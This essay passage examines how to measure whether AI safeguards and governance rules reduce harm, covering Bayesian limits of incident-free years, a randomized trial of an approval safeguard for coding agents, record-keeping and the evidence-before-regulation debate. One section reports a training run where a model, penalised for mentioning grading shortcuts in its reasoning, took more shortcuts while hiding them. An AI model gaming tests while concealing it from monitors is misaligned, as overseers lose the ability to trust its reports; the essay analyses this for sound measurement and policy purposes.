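Some work on evaluating AI policy does not measure outcomes. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) rate how much a proposal emphasises different goals and explicitly exclude whether it would work, so a law could score highly without averting any harm.

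### A penalty that changed the record

A safeguard can also change the measurement without improving the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which a training run in effect penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of gaming the grading, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the job.

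During the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning them. If the signs in its solutions track the true number, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them without mentioning them. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop was in how often certain words appeared, and it is so much larger because a model can mention a shortcut in fewer words. An analyst who relied on those words would have concluded that the penalty prevented most of the cheating.

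In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google took as evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The model might have learned more shortcuts even without the penalty, so this does not show that the penalty also caused the 26% increase. The run was small and not part of any released model.

Google could detect the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. The developer of a chatbot filter could similarly have people review a random sample of the conversations that the filter lets through. Suppose the filter screens about 100,000 conversations a day and catches 1,000 harmful ones a day at first, but only 400 a day after a month. Reviewers check 10,000 of the conversations that passed in each period and find 50 harmful ones in the first and 110 in the second. The filter therefore misses about 500 harmful conversations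 a day at first and 1,100 a day later. The total number of harmful conversations stays at about 1,500 a day, so people have only learned to get past the filter.

### What three quiet years reveal

For a catastrophe that has never happened, the record may consist of nothing but quiet years. If such events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year,

chance of no event in t years = e^(−λt).

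Suppose the rate would be 0.1 a year without a safeguard, or one event per decade.

| Explanation | Events per year | Chance of three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and the safeguard does nothing | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| The danger is real and the safeguard halves it | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| There was never any danger | 0 | 1 |

The probability of three years without an incident is 0.86 if the safeguard halves the rate and 0.74 if it does nothing, a ratio of 1.16. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now assign a 54% chance to the safeguard halving the rate. Three years without an incident are therefore very weak evidence that the safeguard works, and they would be even more likely if the warning had been baseless.

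A ratio of 10 would be fairly strong evidence. After t quiet years the ratio is e^((0.1 − 0.05)t), which reaches 10 after about 46 years. Even if the safeguard eliminated the danger, reaching 10 would take about 23 quiet years. The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe for AI even over three years.

A disaster would not settle whether the rate had halved either. One event in three years is 0.58 times as likely at the halved rate as at the original one, so a 50% probability that the rate had halved would fall to 37%. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 39%.

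Events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as near misses, provide much more evidence about whether a safeguard works. Suppose developers record an average of 10 near misses a year, then 15 in the three years after a safeguard begins, instead of the expected 30. That count is about 100 times as likely if the safeguard halved the rate as if it had no effect. The result extends to catastrophes only if the ratio of near misses to catastrophes is stable.

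### Which AI harms can be measured

A safeguard's effect is easiest to estimate when the harm is frequent, recorded and local. A harm is local if it stays within the place, platform or group of customers that has the safeguard, so that others without the safeguard can serve as a comparison. The table gives a rough judgement for six harms.

| Harm | Frequent | Recorded | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents deleting or corrupting a customer's files | Probably, for a large developer | Yes, in backups and version histories | Yes |
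| Sexual deepfakes on public sites | Yes | Partly, because private sharing leaves no public record | Partly, because users can change sites |
| Payment fraud using AI | Yes | Partly, because banks record the loss but not the tool | Partly, because criminals can target another bank's customers |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes | Partly, because victims rarely know the tool | No |
| Political manipulation using AI | Unknown | Rarely | No |
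| A pandemic or loss of control caused by AI | No | Yes, if it happened | No |

The observed frequency of a harm is not enough to show whether a safeguard reduced it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, there is little evidence that AI content is manipulating people at scale, but such content can be difficult to detect. From this evidence, an analyst could not tell whether a rule had reduced manipulation or there had been little to reduce.

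A threshold design may work for some kinds of fraud. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes comparing transactions just above and just below the value at which a rule requires human review. A bank may process thousands of payments near that cut-off, whereas few AI models are near a compute threshold. However, the bank has to keep the cut-off secret. The paper also suggests using the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, which is less promising because a category has no numerical scale on which to find cases just below it.

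Damage to customers' files meets all three conditions, so a developer could run a trial. Suppose a coding agent deletes or corrupts files without permission in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and the developer builds a safeguard that asks a person to approve risky commands. The developer picks 200 business customers that each run about 1,000 sessions a month. A random half get the safeguard in March and the rest get it in April, and everyone uses the same version of the model throughout.

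The developer should randomise whole companies because colleagues share files and settings. Detecting a halved rate takes about 47,000 sessions per group if sessions are independent. If companies' rates typically differ from the average by about as much as the average itself (ρ = 0.001), the requirement doubles to 94,000. At 1,000 sessions per company, that is 94 companies per group, so 200 in total are enough.

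The outcome should be the number of files that customers restore after unwanted changes, as recorded by their backup systems rather than the safeguard's own alerts. Counting these files regardless of which tool caused the damage would include displaced harm, for example if irritated programmers switch to an agent that never asks for approval. Delaying the safeguard for a month is easier to justify here than for most harms, because customers with good backups can recover their files. But a month is too short to find out whether people eventually approve every request without reading it. To learn that, some companies would have to wait longer for the safeguard, in what Chou and colleagues call a long-term holdback.

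### Records to keep from the start

Analysts can choose a method later, but only if the data it requires was kept. Developers and regulators would need to keep at least the following records.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model version and safeguards active for each request | Developer | Separating a safeguard from a new model |
| Which users or regions had each safeguard, and how the developer chose them | Developer | Finding a comparison group |
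| The number of users, requests and agent runs | Developer | Turning counts into rates |
| Human reviews of a random sample of what a filter let through | Developer | Checking whether behaviour changed or only the record |
| Trials that were inconclusive or abandoned | Developer | Avoiding a record made up of successes |
| Incidents and near misses under one definition, from before a rule begins | Developer and regulator | Measuring the starting level |
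| The same figures from developers that the rule does not cover | Regulator | Comparing covered and uncovered developers |
| The dates of new guidance, funding and court rulings | Regulator | Fixing the start date |
| Reported losses and injuries, whichever tool caused them | Police, banks and health agencies | Measuring displacement |

Several of these follow Chou and colleagues' advice to companies about recording their own experiments. Companies can also log what their software did, since a safeguard may not have worked as announced. Reviewing conversations and keeping detailed logs reduce users' privacy, so a regulator might collect only totals and let approved researchers analyse the rest on the developer's premises.

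Few of these duties existed when Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025. Only the European Union required developers to report on the uses and effects of their models after release. California has since required reports of serious incidents.

### Whether to wait for the evidence

Casper and colleagues quote several people who think governments should have good evidence before they impose demanding rules on AI. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The investor Martin Casado wants to wait until researchers understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047.

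Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Such a measure costs money and may reassure people who are still in danger. If every country adopts it at once, researchers also have no comparison group to help them detect that it has failed.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding evidence can become a reason for delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for years while the harm continued. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later said that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure.

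Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to treat two types of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

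The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because there was strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking killed people, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Ozone is a closer parallel, since the United States banned most CFC spray cans from 1978 largely on the basis of a prediction. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those undisclosed ties justify examining the argument carefully but don't show that it is wrong.

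The two sides agree on more than it appears, since Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, monitoring and incident reports, although they did not say what part regulators should play. The disagreement over substantive rules against rare catastrophes is harder to resolve. Laboratory trials and near misses can provide evidence that a danger exists before there is any rule against it. But evidence that a rule reduces the danger usually requires someone to adopt the rule first, and for a once-a-decade event, gathering it could then take 46 years. Requiring that evidence before adopting any rule would therefore amount to deciding never to adopt one.

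Legislators can instead ask how effective a rule would have to be to justify its cost. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent a $10 billion disaster. If the disaster would otherwise happen 0.1 times a year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the rule covers its cost if it cuts the risk by 10%. If the true rate is 0.01, the rule would have to eliminate the risk entirely. Three years without a disaster would hardly help to distinguish between these rates, since the probability of such a period is 0.74 at the first rate and 0.97 at the second. So evidence about the size of the danger is worth having before legislators adopt a costly rule, even when they can't get evidence about the rule's effect.

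Process rules are easier to justify, but Casper and colleagues may be too optimistic about them. They call the cost of unnecessarily registering a few companies "practically negligible" but don't estimate it. Most of their 15 proposals concern plans, security and documents. Only monitoring reports and incident reports would directly record harm, and neither could be used to estimate a rule's effect on harm without figures from before the rule or from developers it does not cover.

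A legislature could fix this when it writes the law. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends stating, for each harm, how it arises, where a rule could interrupt it, and what evidence would distinguish between competing explanations. A law could require incident reports a year before its other requirements take effect, require them from developers below its threshold too, and set a date for comparing those developers with the ones above it.
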